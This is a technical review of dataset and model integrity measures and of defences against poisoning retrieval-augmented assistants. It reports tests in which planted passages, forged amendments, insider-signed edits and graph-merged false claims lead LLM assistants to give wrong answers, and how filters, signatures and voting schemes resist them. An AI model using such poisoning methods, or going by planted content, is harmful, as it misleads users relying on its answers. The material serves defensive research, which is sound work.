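leaf = SHA-256(identifier, label, audio hash, feature hash)

The program builds a Merkle tree from these leaves, and the dataset's owner signs the root. The training software recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the result differs.

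Signing catches labels changed after signing, but not wrong labels from a compromised annotation company, which Dahme also lists as a possible attacker. Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of vehicle would have exposed the attack in either case. Dahme wrote code for the signed pipeline and shows it rejecting a poisoned file, but does not measure its cost.

*Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (Ali and Cassioli, 2026) measured the overhead of a more detailed tree. An ordinary tree over a table has one leaf per row, so it can show which row changed but not which cell. The paper's tree has a leaf for every cell, labelled with its column and row. For a model, it has a leaf for each named block of weights. In tests on small synthetic files, the tree located every change.

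| Table with 50 rows | 3 columns | 10 columns | 30 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build ordinary tree | 5.3 ms | 6.7 ms | 6.6 ms |
| Time to build detailed tree | 21.8 ms | 66.4 ms | 194.8 ms |
| Cells to inspect after a change, ordinary tree | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Cells to inspect after a change, detailed tree | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the paper's tests, building the tree always took under a second, but the tables were tiny. If the time grew in proportion to the number of cells, a table with 30 columns and 100,000 rows would take about six and a half minutes. That is still a short time for something the owner does once.

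Finding the altered cell also requires an authentic copy of the file or its hash tree, because the root hash alone shows only that something changed. Anyone who has the authentic file and just wants correct data can use it instead. Knowing which cells changed is useful to a company that has already trained a model on the altered file. It may need only a little retraining if two labels changed, but would need a full investigation if thousands did.

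### Signers and public logs

A signature is trustworthy only if the signer keeps control of the private key. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, tries to reduce the risk of losing that control by not requiring developers to keep a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for a model. The training software proves its identity, or its developer's, to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public transparency log, where anyone can add entries but nobody can remove them.

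A rogue employee who can obtain a valid signature could still sign a tampered model in the company's name, but the signature would appear in the public log. The company would find it there only if somebody checked. The documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*, a tool that uses Sigstore, tells signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity and describes an automatic monitor as still in development. The log can shorten the time before a company discovers a forgery, but it doesn't stop users from installing the forged model before then.

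Carlini and colleagues want similar logs for datasets. A compromised maintainer could send most people the genuine index and one target an altered one, each with correct hashes and a valid signature. If every index had to appear in a public log, the target could see that its copy differed from everyone else's.

Users also need a reliable way to learn whose signature to expect. Josefsson (2026), in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a post to a security mailing list, doesn't regard Sigstore's dependence on a central log as a major problem, since independent monitors and witnesses are there to check the log. He is more critical of how newer signing tools handle public key distribution, a problem he thinks they have given up on solving. Ali and Cassioli avoid needing a log operator by recording their roots on a public blockchain, where the owner pays a transaction fee. But anyone can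 register any root there, so users still have to get the owner's address from a trustworthy source, such as the organisation's website.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that links a finished model to its training data, which the measures above don't do. It trains the model inside a locked-down environment, hashes the dataset and the model, and signs a record of both. If a dataset were later found to be poisoned, someone could search these records for the models trained on it. The environment runs a fixed workflow and doesn't accept arbitrary outside code, which limits what developers can do with it.

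| Tool | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Detects a changed file | The source of the hash |
| Signature | Identifies who approved the file | The signer's judgement and control of the key |
| Signed Merkle root | Covers every item and can help locate a change | The same signer |
| Transparency log | Makes hidden or conflicting signatures discoverable | Somebody to monitor the log |
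| Signed training record | Connects a model to its data | The platform that did the training |

### The computing cost

Hashing a large model takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found in *Sentry* that an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters and fills about 8.6 gigabytes. At that rate, a 700-gigabyte model would take up to 35 minutes. That delay is tolerable once, after a download, but less so every time a server loads the model. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking every time because insiders can alter files that have already passed a check. They cite an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's models in 2024.

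Sentry moves the hashing to the graphics processor that will run the model. It divides the file into blocks, hashes thousands of them at once and combines the results in a Merkle tree. With SHA-3, a newer hash function, it was up to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor, which would cut 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. With the more common SHA-256, which many ordinary processors have special circuits to compute, it was between 1.1 and 30 times as fast on the same graphics card. The most efficient version needed 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL, or 0.6% of the model's size. Creating the signature took about 9 milliseconds.

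Datasets are harder to check because training software shuffles the examples, and an ordinary hash of the whole file depends on their order. Sentry uses a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the individual examples and starts again from zero each time the sum reaches a fixed limit. If the limit is 16 and three examples have the hashes 5, 9 and 14, the sum of 28 becomes 12, whatever order the examples arrive in. Changing the second example so that its hash is 10 makes the total 13. Real hashes are far longer, and the system keeps a separate total for each data supplier so that it can check each supplier's signature.

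When examples were loaded 32 at a time, checking them on an ordinary processor took 41% of the preparation time for a set of small images and 76% for a set of short texts. Sentry reduced these shares to 13% and 5%. Storing a hash for every example made the image set 6.5% larger and the text set 5% larger.

The total is complete only after the model has trained on every example. If the total doesn't match, the developer knows to throw away that round of training, but the check can't stop the model from training on an altered example. To prevent that, the developer would have to check the dataset before training or compare each example with its own stored hash.

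The added time looks too small to justify skipping the checks. However, the tests stopped at 1.6 billion parameters and about 50,000 examples, and Sentry runs only on NVIDIA hardware. Gan and Ghodsi also assume that the signers, the users' machines and the system that issues keys are secure. If they are, the check protects against a compromised model hub, tampering during download and tampering on the user's disk.

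### Few datasets publish hashes, and few tools use them

After Carlini's team told the maintainers of ten datasets about split-view poisoning, six of the datasets added SHA-256 hashes of their images: Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M and three parts of LAION-5B. But MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three large datasets released after the paper first appeared, listed their images without hashes.

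Publishing hashes also doesn't help if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older collections of celebrity photographs, had hashes but no official download tool. The researchers examined the six most popular unofficial tools for each dataset and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. The one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate program.

The situation is more promising for large datasets because most people use the same tool, img2dataset, which accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added an optional hash check to it. Many users may leave the check off because it can discard more than half of an older dataset. The paper doesn't report how many have turned it on.

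### Model signing has moved faster

Signing is more developed for models than for datasets. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The software lists the path and hash of each model file in a manifest (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*), then signs the manifest. A separate specification followed in June 2025 so that developers could write compatible tools in other programming languages.

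NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. In OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (July 2026), the project's leader Mihai Maruseac says that the model-sharing site Kaggle signs models as users upload them and verifies the signatures on its servers. He hopes that PyTorch, the most common software for building models, will eventually refuse to load a model whose signature fails. Until then, users who don't verify signatures themselves depend on the site's check.

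*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and covered models published up to the end of 2023. Hugging Face let developers sign changes to their models but had no stated policy on signing, while Maven Central, a library of Java software, had required signatures since 2005. Hugging Face also didn't show users' public keys, so the researchers had to trust the site's own labels to tell which signatures were valid. Signatures are meant to make that trust unnecessary. The survey predates OpenSSF's software, and Maruseac gives no figure for the share of models on any public site that now carry signatures.

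A valid signature can also come from the wrong person. Maruseac describes copies of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face. Security researchers had uploaded them under similar names to show that a model's name doesn't prove who published it. The user has to check that the signature is Meta's, not just that the model is signed.

A developer's signature also doesn't cover the compressed copies that many people run, a problem that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls the verifiability gap. OpenSSF plans to address it in version 2 of its format, which would let a signed statement record that one model is a compressed version of another. The statement would show who claims to have compressed the model, but the user would still have to trust that person or repeat the compression. The design is unfinished. An early proposal put each signed statement on its own line of a single file, and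 Maruseac points out that someone could delete a line.

Dataset signing was still only a plan in July 2026, more than a year after Google (2025), which helped develop the signing software, said it hoped to add it. The technical change seems small, because the software treats a model as a folder of files and Maruseac says it would need almost no changes to sign other kinds of files. Adoption is likely to be harder, since dataset maintainers, download tools and training software would all have to support signing.

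### What governments recommend

The joint guidance from the NSA and its partner agencies made most of these measures official advice in May 2025. It recommends that maintainers attach a hash to every item their datasets refer to, and that users discard any item that fails the check. Its advice on split-view poisoning doesn't estimate how much data users would lose by doing so, but it does suggest that maintainers periodically download the items again and examine any that have changed. Maintainers could then approve harmless changes and publish new hashes, though for Conceptual Captions 3M they would have to judge 1.8 million images.

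NSA also advises organisations to sign a dataset when they receive it, keep it in a signed database and verify the database before each round of training. If the check fails, they should stop training and investigate. NSA recommends signature methods that a future quantum computer could not break, which matters for records that people may rely on many years from now. For sites such as Wikipedia, it repeats the advice to randomise the order of copying or hold back edits for review.

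None of this is compulsory. The US cybersecurity agency's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (CISA, 2025), only encourages government bodies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

The advice is weakest for data crawled from the open web, which has no approved original to hash. NSA suggests accepting an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison all of them. This would stop an attacker who controls a single domain, but might not stop the Pravda network, whose many sites already publish the same material. It would also remove accurate pages that only one site carries. NSA advises organisations that can't examine crawled data properly to avoid it until there are better ways to establish trust. Few developers of large language models could follow that advice, because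 most of their training text comes from web pages.

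## How much does filtering documents by origin reduce retrieval poisoning?

A company can list every document its travel assistant may use, which a developer who crawls the web can't do. A provenance filter then excludes a forged policy, however convincing it is. The most thorough test of this is a thesis by He on an assistant for UK building regulations. With the filter on, no planted passage reached the model, but some of the attacker's claims still did.

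### The building-regulations experiment

The assistant ran on LightRAG, open-source software that answers from document passages and from a graph of facts that a language model extracts from those passages. The corpus was two official volumes, split into 850 passages. Of the 150 test questions, 93 concerned life safety, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. The author registered the hypotheses and pass marks before the first attack, which ruled out choosing a measure afterwards to make the results look better.

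The attacker in these tests could add documents but couldn't alter existing ones.

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Result with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Five passages per question, in the style of PoisonedRAG, that repeat the question and give a wrong value | Succeeded on 33 of 150 questions |
| Graph | Five passages per question that link a familiar term to a conflicting rule | Succeeded on 22 of 150 questions |
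| Forged amendment | A notice that a 2026 amendment has changed a value (three cases) | All 18 answers repeated the false value |
| Adaptive | Graph-attack passages rewritten to get past a particular defence | No better than the ordinary graph attack |

The text attack's 22% success rate is far below the 97% that PoisonedRAG reached on Natural Questions, probably in part because the model read up to 20 passages instead of five, along with facts from the graph. The thesis also used stricter scoring, so its rate understates the damage. The correct value was missing from about 60% of the answers, and the attacker's value had replaced it in about a quarter.

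Users would have had little warning that an answer was wrong. Without a defence, poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but reduced the share of firmly worded answers by only 4.3 points. When asked to rate its own confidence, the model gave 75% of its answers the top mark even with the poison present.

### Three defences in eight combinations

The origin filter reranks the passages that the search returns. It adds a trust score to the usual similarity score and subtracts points for passages that look unusual:

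score = α × similarity + β × trust − γ × oddity

The three weights are fixed. Trust is 2 if the passage's file is on the hash manifest and has the right hash, and −1 if the filter can't trace the passage to the manifest. Only the 20 highest-scoring passages reach the model. The difference in trust pushed every planted passage out of the top 20, so in practice the filter excluded unlisted documents.

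A graph check compares numbers in the graph with 145 official values and deletes any relation that contradicts an official value. After the model writes its answer, a citation check uses a second model to judge whether the cited evidence supports each sentence. If it can't confirm that every sentence is supported, it replaces the answer with advice to consult the original text.

The author ran every combination against the graph attack on 72 questions. The text attack, with its 33 successes, never faced these defences.

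| Defences switched on | Attack success | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Origin filter | 2.3% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Origin filter and graph check | 1.9% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Origin filter and citation check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
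| Graph check and citation check | 4.6% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | 23% |

The registered target was an attack success rate of no more than 7.9%, half the undefended rate. Every combination except the graph check alone met it. But the two rows with a perfect score are among the least useful, because the citation check refused most questions, including clean ones. With that check on, the assistant answered fewer poisoned questions correctly than with no defence. The origin filter alone let a few attacks through, but it refused no questions and doubled the share of poisoned questions the assistant answered correctly.

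The citation check did so badly partly because LightRAG cites whole files, so the checker had to compare each sentence with many unrelated passages and could rarely confirm anything. In the main test, the checker never found a contradiction. A checker that received the exact passage might refuse much less often, but it would still have trouble detecting poison, because a planted passage does support the attacker's false answer. With the origin filter off, 110 of the 115 wrong answers that passed the citation check cited a planted passage.

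The graph check made no measurable difference. It had official values for only about half the questions, and the attack relied mostly on claims that a different rule applied, which can't be refuted with a list of correct numbers.

### Why the filter cost so little

In one run with all the defences on, the search found about 55 planted passages per poisoned question, and none of them was among the 2,876 passages that reached the model. The filter removes documents that aren't on the manifest, whatever their wording, which is why rewriting the passages didn't help the adaptive attacker. For the same reason, the filter would probably remove the text attack's passages just as reliably, although nobody ran that test. None of the attacks tried to change the manifest itself. A real attacker who knew about the filter would probably target the person or account that maintains the manifest.

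In the registered test on an unpoisoned corpus, the version of the filter used here did not change accuracy, and the author could rule out a loss of more than 4.64 points. That limit had to be below 5 points for the filter to pass, so it passed by the equivalent of about half a question. Another version, which differed only in how it calculated the oddity score, lost 32 points. Every official passage has the same trust score, so trust can't change their order, and the loss must have come from the search for unusual passages. An operator who excludes unlisted files without running that search would avoid the risk.

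The clean questions were also an easy test of whether filtering makes ordinary answers worse, because the author wrote them all from documents on the manifest. The filter removes only unlisted documents, so it could hardly harm those answers. A harder test would use questions whose answers are in documents that should be on the manifest but aren't.

### Claims that reached the model through the graph

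With the origin filter alone, attacks succeeded in 5 of 216 answers, and in 9 and 11 answers in repeat runs after corrections to the other two defences. The false claims had come through the graph, and none of these answers cited a planted passage. They weren't ordinary mistakes, since the attacker's value never replaced the correct one in 450 answers from the clean corpus.

When LightRAG indexes a document, a language model picks out the things the document mentions and the relations between them, and writes a short description of each. If several documents mention the same thing, LightRAG merges their descriptions into one. In the hotel example, the entry for "hotel limit" might combine the genuine policy's £150 with the forged page's £750. The merged text doesn't record which document supplied which part, so a filter can't identify the forged part by its origin. Even if the filter discards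 every passage of the forged page, the model can still receive the £750 figure through the description.

The full text that the model received was captured three times for each of two successful attacks. In all six captures, the poisoned claim appeared in the graph descriptions and not in the passages. This shows how the leak works but not how often it happens, because most of the 72 questions had no capture.

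Graphs built this way are sensitive to small changes in the source text. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) reduced the accuracy of a graph-based system from 95% to 50% by altering less than 0.05% of a corpus.

The obvious remedy is to check documents before indexing them, so the language model never extracts anything from an unapproved page. He's thesis recommends this, but its experiment applied the filter only after the search. An assistant that retrieves passages without building a graph doesn't have this leak, but it still needs a filter. Even with the graph switched off, the text attack reduced accuracy on the targeted questions from 92% to 71%.

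### A genuine amendment that nobody had registered

Official amendments change building rules, and a new amendment is unlisted until somebody registers it. To test the filter's effect on a new amendment, the author added a genuine one from 2026 to the corpus and wrote 20 questions that depended on it, keeping the filter on throughout.

| Status of the amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
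| Not in the corpus | 3 of 20 |
| In the corpus but not on the manifest | 17 of 20 |
| In the corpus and on the manifest | 16 of 20 |

The filter removed the amendment's passages, as designed, because the amendment was not on the manifest. Its information still reached the model through the graph descriptions, the same route the poison took, so leaving it off the manifest seemed to do no harm. Of the 16 questions where the amendment's wording was distinctive enough to trace, that wording appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 and in the passages for none.

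An operator who closes the leak by checking documents before indexing would lose this accidental benefit. An unregistered amendment would then be missing from the index, and the assistant would probably answer about 3 of the 20 questions correctly instead of 17. A strict origin filter therefore requires operators to register new documents promptly, and users will get some wrong answers until those documents are registered.

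The forged amendments show why that drawback may be worth accepting. In one case, a false notice raised the minimum width of certain escape stairs from 800 mm to 900 mm. The assistant gave 800 mm as the earlier figure and said that the amendment had replaced it, as it should for a real amendment. The only way to tell the false notice from a real one is by whether the government issued it, not by its wording, and a manifest can record that.

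However, a manifest doesn't show which official document applies. Using two larger collections of only genuine documents, the author asked the assistant five questions about rules due to take effect 18 days later. With each collection, the assistant answered one of the five questions as if the rule were already in force. Five questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but the mistake occurred without an attacker, and a filter that checks only where a document came from would not prevent it.

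### Signed documents and insiders with keys

Someone has to keep a manifest up to date. If publishers sign their documents, an operator can instead admit any document signed by a publisher it trusts, including newly issued amendments.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) tested this kind of document admission for government assistants. The first version, from April 2026, describes a system that checks each new document's hash and signature, then looks for contradictions with existing documents. The tests used 200 questions and a corpus of 500 passages.

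| Attacker | No defence | Signature check only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with unsigned documents | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Outsider with forged signatures | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8% | 8% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key who knows the defence | 11% | 11% | 0% |

The signature check stopped every attack by outsiders but made no difference to attacks by insiders. A later version of the paper states the reason as a formal proposition. An insider holds a key that the system accepts, so they can change a figure in a genuine document and sign the result. The check admits the altered document because the signature is valid.

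The argument holds for any check that tests only origin and needs only one person's approval, but not for a rule that requires two signatures, like the two-person rule for system prompts. Signatures are still useful against insiders, because investigators can see whose key approved the false page and start there.

The full system's 0% attack success rate against insiders comes from comparing texts, and it applies only to new documents. When Patil had the insider replace 20 existing documents with copies that differed by a single number, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. The system treated the edited documents as part of its trusted baseline and didn't examine them. Patil recommends recording a hash of every document when the system goes live, which would reveal any later edit. The people who can edit documents should not control the hashes.

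The baseline also has to be clean. When a tenth of the corpus was poisoned before the defence started, 12.9% of attacks succeeded.

Signed admission would be attractive because it would add little processing time. Checking a hash and a signature takes the same short time however large the corpus is, and Patil estimates that comparing a new document with a million existing ones would take about 50 milliseconds. The main obstacle is that most government documents are unsigned, although the US Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The experiment was also small, and attacks rarely succeeded even on the undefended system, so it could reveal little difference between defences. Patil has not tested signatures in a larger experiment, and the current version of the paper is instead about altered numbers, which defences that compare passages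 by overall meaning tend to miss.

### Labels and weights instead of exclusion

Excluding every unlisted document is too strict for many corpora. A milder approach keeps doubtful documents but has the model or the retriever give them less weight.

In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested trust ratings against their own attack on graph-based retrieval systems, which plants a false relation where several questions depend on the same fact. They added a sentence to every text in the corpus rating its trustworthiness, with 5 out of 5 for clean sources and 3 out of 5 for questionable ones. This lowered the attack's success rate on one set of questions from 89.2% to 45.7%. The other defences in the study were much less effective, and rewording the question or letting the model draw on its own knowledge lowered success by at most 6 percentage points.

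A drop that large from one added sentence suggests that models use information about a source's reliability when they are given it. But the researchers knew which texts they had planted and rated them accordingly. An operator would have to guess, and would sometimes rate a forged page 5 out of 5 or a good one 3. Even with perfect ratings, nearly half of the attacks succeeded, because the model still received the planted text and could base its answer on it.

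Weighting acts earlier, on the ranking. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity score by a fixed reliability value for its type of source:

score = similarity × reliability

The reliability scores are 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government pages, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. A planted AI-generated page with a similarity of 0.90 would score 0.27 (0.90 × 0.30), so it would rank below a government page with a similarity of 0.60, which would score 0.54 (0.60 × 0.90).

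Even this heavy penalty kept few of the planted documents out of the results. The test used 120 health documents, ten of them planted, and ten questions with five documents retrieved for each. The planted share of the retrieved documents fell from 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 out of 50. Four questions improved, four stayed the same and two got worse, apparently because the weights also pushed down harmless documents from low-rated sources. The share of relevant documents rose from 48% to 72%, so the weights improved relevance more than security. With only ten questions, either result could be partly luck.

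The planted documents were also accurately labelled as AI-generated or written by users. An attacker who could label a page as peer-reviewed would give it the highest weight instead of the lowest, and the researchers found that falsely labelled documents were harder to suppress. A source label protects the system only if it is based on something the attacker can't forge, such as a signature or the account that uploaded the file.

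In *RAG-H*, Ceraku (2026) built a more elaborate system for analysts who track cyberattacks. It scores each report on arrival by its signature, format and publisher, rejects the least trusted and marks those with middling scores as low-confidence. It then ranks reports partly by how much other reports in the corpus support them. In a test corpus where 90 of 300 documents were malicious, the median share of planted documents among those retrieved fell from about 60% to about 40%. The system also declined to answer more often. Ceraku regards these refusals as safer, which may be right for an analyst who can look further, but they made the system less accurate than the undefended one on both the clean and the poisoned corpus.

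These three studies used different attacks and corpora, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. In all three, unlike in the exclusion tests, large amounts of planted text kept reaching the model.

### Removing a compromised source

A bad document will eventually get past any filter, and the operator will then have to find it and any others from the same source. That is difficult if the system has stored only the text.

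Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026), in *RAGtrap*, propose keeping a signed record for every passage. When a document arrives, their software splits it into passages and records each one's address, supplier, SHA-256 hash and time of arrival. It then builds two indexes. One maps each hash to its record, which identifies who supplied a suspect passage. The other lists each supplier's passages. Revoking a supplier deletes all the passages on its list and blocks new ones.

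To test revocation, they planted three passages from one attacker in each of 206 documents that also held honest text.

| Method | Planted passages removed | Honest passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every document that contains a planted passage | 618 | 672 |
| Revoke the attacker as a source | 618 | 0 |

Revocation was also fast. In a corpus of 4.4 million passages held in memory, finding and deleting 100 passages took 43 microseconds, compared with 208 milliseconds for searching the whole corpus. The records take up 575 megabytes per million passages.

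Revocation achieved a perfect result because the researchers assigned all the planted passages to one supplier and gave it no honest ones. Real suppliers seldom provide only poisoned documents. The paper's sample record identifies the supplier by its web domain, so revoking Reddit because of one planted comment would also remove every honest thread. Similarly, revoking an employee whose account was stolen would remove years of good work. An operator could record individual accounts, or revoke only documents that arrived after a certain date, but the experiment didn't test either option.

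Tracing a suspect passage requires an exact copy of it, so whether the lookup works depends on how the investigator obtained the text.

| Text the investigator has | Does the lookup find its source? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The passage as stored in the corpus | Yes, if only one source supplied it | Nothing needed |
| A copy from an answer log that differs slightly | No | Logging the identifiers of retrieved passages |
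| A version that a later step rewrote | No | Hashing before the rewriting |
| The web page, collected again after it changed | No | Looking up the stored copy instead |
| Text that entered without passing the recording step | No | No remedy proposed |

The lookup traced 99% of 500 planted passages when their text was unaltered. It missed five because an honest source had supplied identical text, and in such cases it returns no answer instead of guessing. When the researchers altered 30% of the suspect passages, it traced 69%, and when they altered half, it traced 50%. The drop reflects the share of passages altered, since an exact hash misses every altered passage. In practice, these results support logging which stored passages the model received for each answer.

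An operator without such records can still investigate. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which users report a wrong answer and a language model judges which retrieved texts caused it. When Kapelinski and Kreutz ran this method on 1,000 suspect passages, it found 96% of the planted ones and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones. It took 1.7 seconds per passage, about 21,000 times as long as a hash lookup. However, the lookup can only identify who supplied a passage, while the language model can suggest that it is poisoned. RAGtrap is used after someone has already found the problem.

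The leak seen in the building-regulations experiment also complicates revocation. RAGtrap identifies which passages to delete, along with their search entries and cached copies, but a graph description that merged a false claim with genuine text does not come from a single supplier. The operator of a graph-based assistant would probably have to rebuild the affected descriptions from the remaining documents.

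### From official manuals to the open web

Origin filters suit a corpus like the building regulations very well because one publisher issues the documents, new ones appear rarely enough for a person to register them, and users would be worse off with a plausible unofficial answer than with none.

Company documents are harder to filter by origin because hundreds of employees may have the right to publish. An employee's page with a false £750 limit on hotel costs would still be a genuine company document. A stricter rule could accept statements about travel spending only from the finance office. That would stop most insiders, but someone would have to decide which office has authority over each subject, and the studies here didn't test such a rule.

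A threat intelligence corpus is valuable because it contains prompt reports from many publishers, whose quality varies. An approved list would delay or exclude some of the most useful reports, so Ceraku scored sources instead. Scoring keeps the corpus open but gives weaker protection against poisoning.

An assistant that searches the web needs pages that nobody has approved, often because they are new. It could use only well-known sites, but a site's reputation is weak evidence about any particular page or comment on it. Criminals in the Dark Sourcery campaign posted fake support numbers on government and university websites, which a filter based on source type would rank near the top. And a planted Reddit comment has the same web address as the rest of the thread.

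Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, propose using the search engine's ranking as a rough guide to reliability, arguing that search companies have spent two decades fighting manipulation and that top positions are hard to capture. In their method, a model answers the question from each retrieved page separately, and a second model marks which answers contradict each other. The method then keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked pages. Suppose the search returns five pages, and the only contradiction is between the third and the fifth. Two groups of four are possible, and the method keeps the one with the third page because it ranks higher than the fifth.

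Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a malicious page ending up in the chosen group becomes very small as the number of pages grows. The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages, that the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction, and that honest pages contradict the false one. There may be plenty of such honest pages for a question like which airline has the best safety record. But hardly any accurate pages existed for the hot-dog contest and the rabies hoax, so the planted ones could have made up most of the results. The hotel question would be a problem even in a private corpus, because only one genuine page gives the limit, and pages about trains or meals may contradict neither £150 nor £750. The method would then keep whichever of the two hotel pages ranked higher, which could easily be the forged one.

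## Do defences that read the text do better than checks on its origin?

Checks on origin can't help when a corpus has no approved list, as on the open web, or when the attacker has the right to approve documents. Content-based defences, which examine the text or the model's reaction to it, can work in both situations. In published tests, several cut attack success from around 90% to a few per cent. These results may look stronger than they are, because a good model can answer most of the standard test questions without any documents, and few of the tests used attackers who knew about the defence.

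### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads all the retrieved passages together, one planted passage can discredit the others, for example by calling the correct answer out of date. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a defence called RobustRAG that prevents this. The model answers the question separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, and the system then combines the answers. A planted passage can spoil only the answer from its own group, however persuasive it is.

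This separation makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question on which each passage gets one vote. Suppose the system retrieves k passages, of which the attacker controls at most m. That leaves k − m honest passages, some of which may not address the question and so cast no vote. If the most popular answer among the honest passages has a votes and the runner-up has b, the attacker can do no better than add m votes to the runner-up. The honest winner must therefore win whenever

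a − b > m

With ten passages retrieved, the condition works out like this:

| Planted passages (m) | Honest votes for the correct answer (a) | Honest votes for the runner-up (b) | Lead | Must the correct answer win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No, the attacker can force a tie |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No, the attacker can force a tie |

If every honest passage supports the correct answer, the guarantee holds as long as fewer than half of the passages are planted. In the hotel question in the last row, only the travel policy gives the £150 limit, so a single forged page removes the guarantee. Many benchmark questions are nearly as vulnerable, because few of the retrieved passages give the answer.

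Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer and discards the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Suppose a keyword must appear in three answers to be kept and the attacker controls one passage. The attacker can then affect only keywords that appear in exactly two of the answers from the other passages, because one more appearance would bring them up to three. To certify a question, the researchers run the model on every possible combination of these borderline keywords and check that the final answer is always correct. They don't certify questions with more than 15 borderline keywords, which would mean over 32,768 combinations.

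On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly with no malicious passages planted, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could certify that no attacker within an assumed limit could force a wrong answer, even one who knew exactly how the defence worked. In most tests, that limit was one malicious passage among ten. The system may answer many of the other questions correctly, but without a guarantee. Certification also requires the honest passages and the correct answer, so an operator can't certify the answer to a live question.

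Separate answers require many runs of the model. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, tried to get a guarantee more cheaply by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Their system retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It looks for the group whose embedding lies closest to more than half of the others, and gives the model a weighted average of that group's three passages. The method relies on most groups being free of poison. With K passages retrieved, m of them planted, and groups of n, that means

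C(K − m, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. One planted passage among eight leaves 35 clean groups out of 56, which is a majority. Two leave only 20. The default settings therefore meet the condition for a single planted passage. The main tests used a poisoning rate of 20%, or 1.6 passages in eight, so some of them may have fallen outside it.

Even when the condition holds, PRA-RAG guarantees less than RobustRAG, because it limits how far the averaged embedding can move but does not guarantee a correct answer. In a comparison by Tan and colleagues using HotpotQA and Mistral-7B, attack success was 3% with PRA-RAG and 24% with RobustRAG. But PRA-RAG was less useful, answering 37% of the attacked questions correctly, compared with 56% for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG's clear advantage was speed, at about 6 seconds per question on Natural Questions, compared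 with 27 for RobustRAG.

### Demoting passages tuned for the search

In *ProGRank*, Yin, Qi and Cheng (2026) look for signs that an attacker has tuned a passage's wording to the retriever. They expect a tuned passage's score to depend on a few fragile features, while an ordinary page matches the question in many small ways.

Their program scores each candidate passage 20 times, randomly hiding some of its words and switching off parts of the retriever. Each time, it computes a gradient, which shows how the score would respond to small changes in one layer of the retriever's weights. It then checks how well the gradients agree:

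consistency = length of the average gradient ÷ root-mean-square length of the gradients

A real gradient is a long list of numbers, but this example uses one number per run. If four runs give 1, 1, 1 and 1, consistency is 1. If they give 2, 0, 2 and 0, the average is still 1 but the root mean square is about 1.41, so consistency falls to 0.71. ProGRank uses the negative logarithm of consistency as a penalty, which is about 0.35 in the second case. It adds a second penalty for runs that are far from the average, then subtracts the weighted sum of the two penalties from the passage's similarity score.

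Without a defence, three kinds of attack succeeded on average 76% to 91% of the time across three question sets, as scored by a judging model. With the ProGRank defence, none succeeded. When the attacker tuned passages to evade ProGRank, the success rate rose to between 1.6% and 3.4%.

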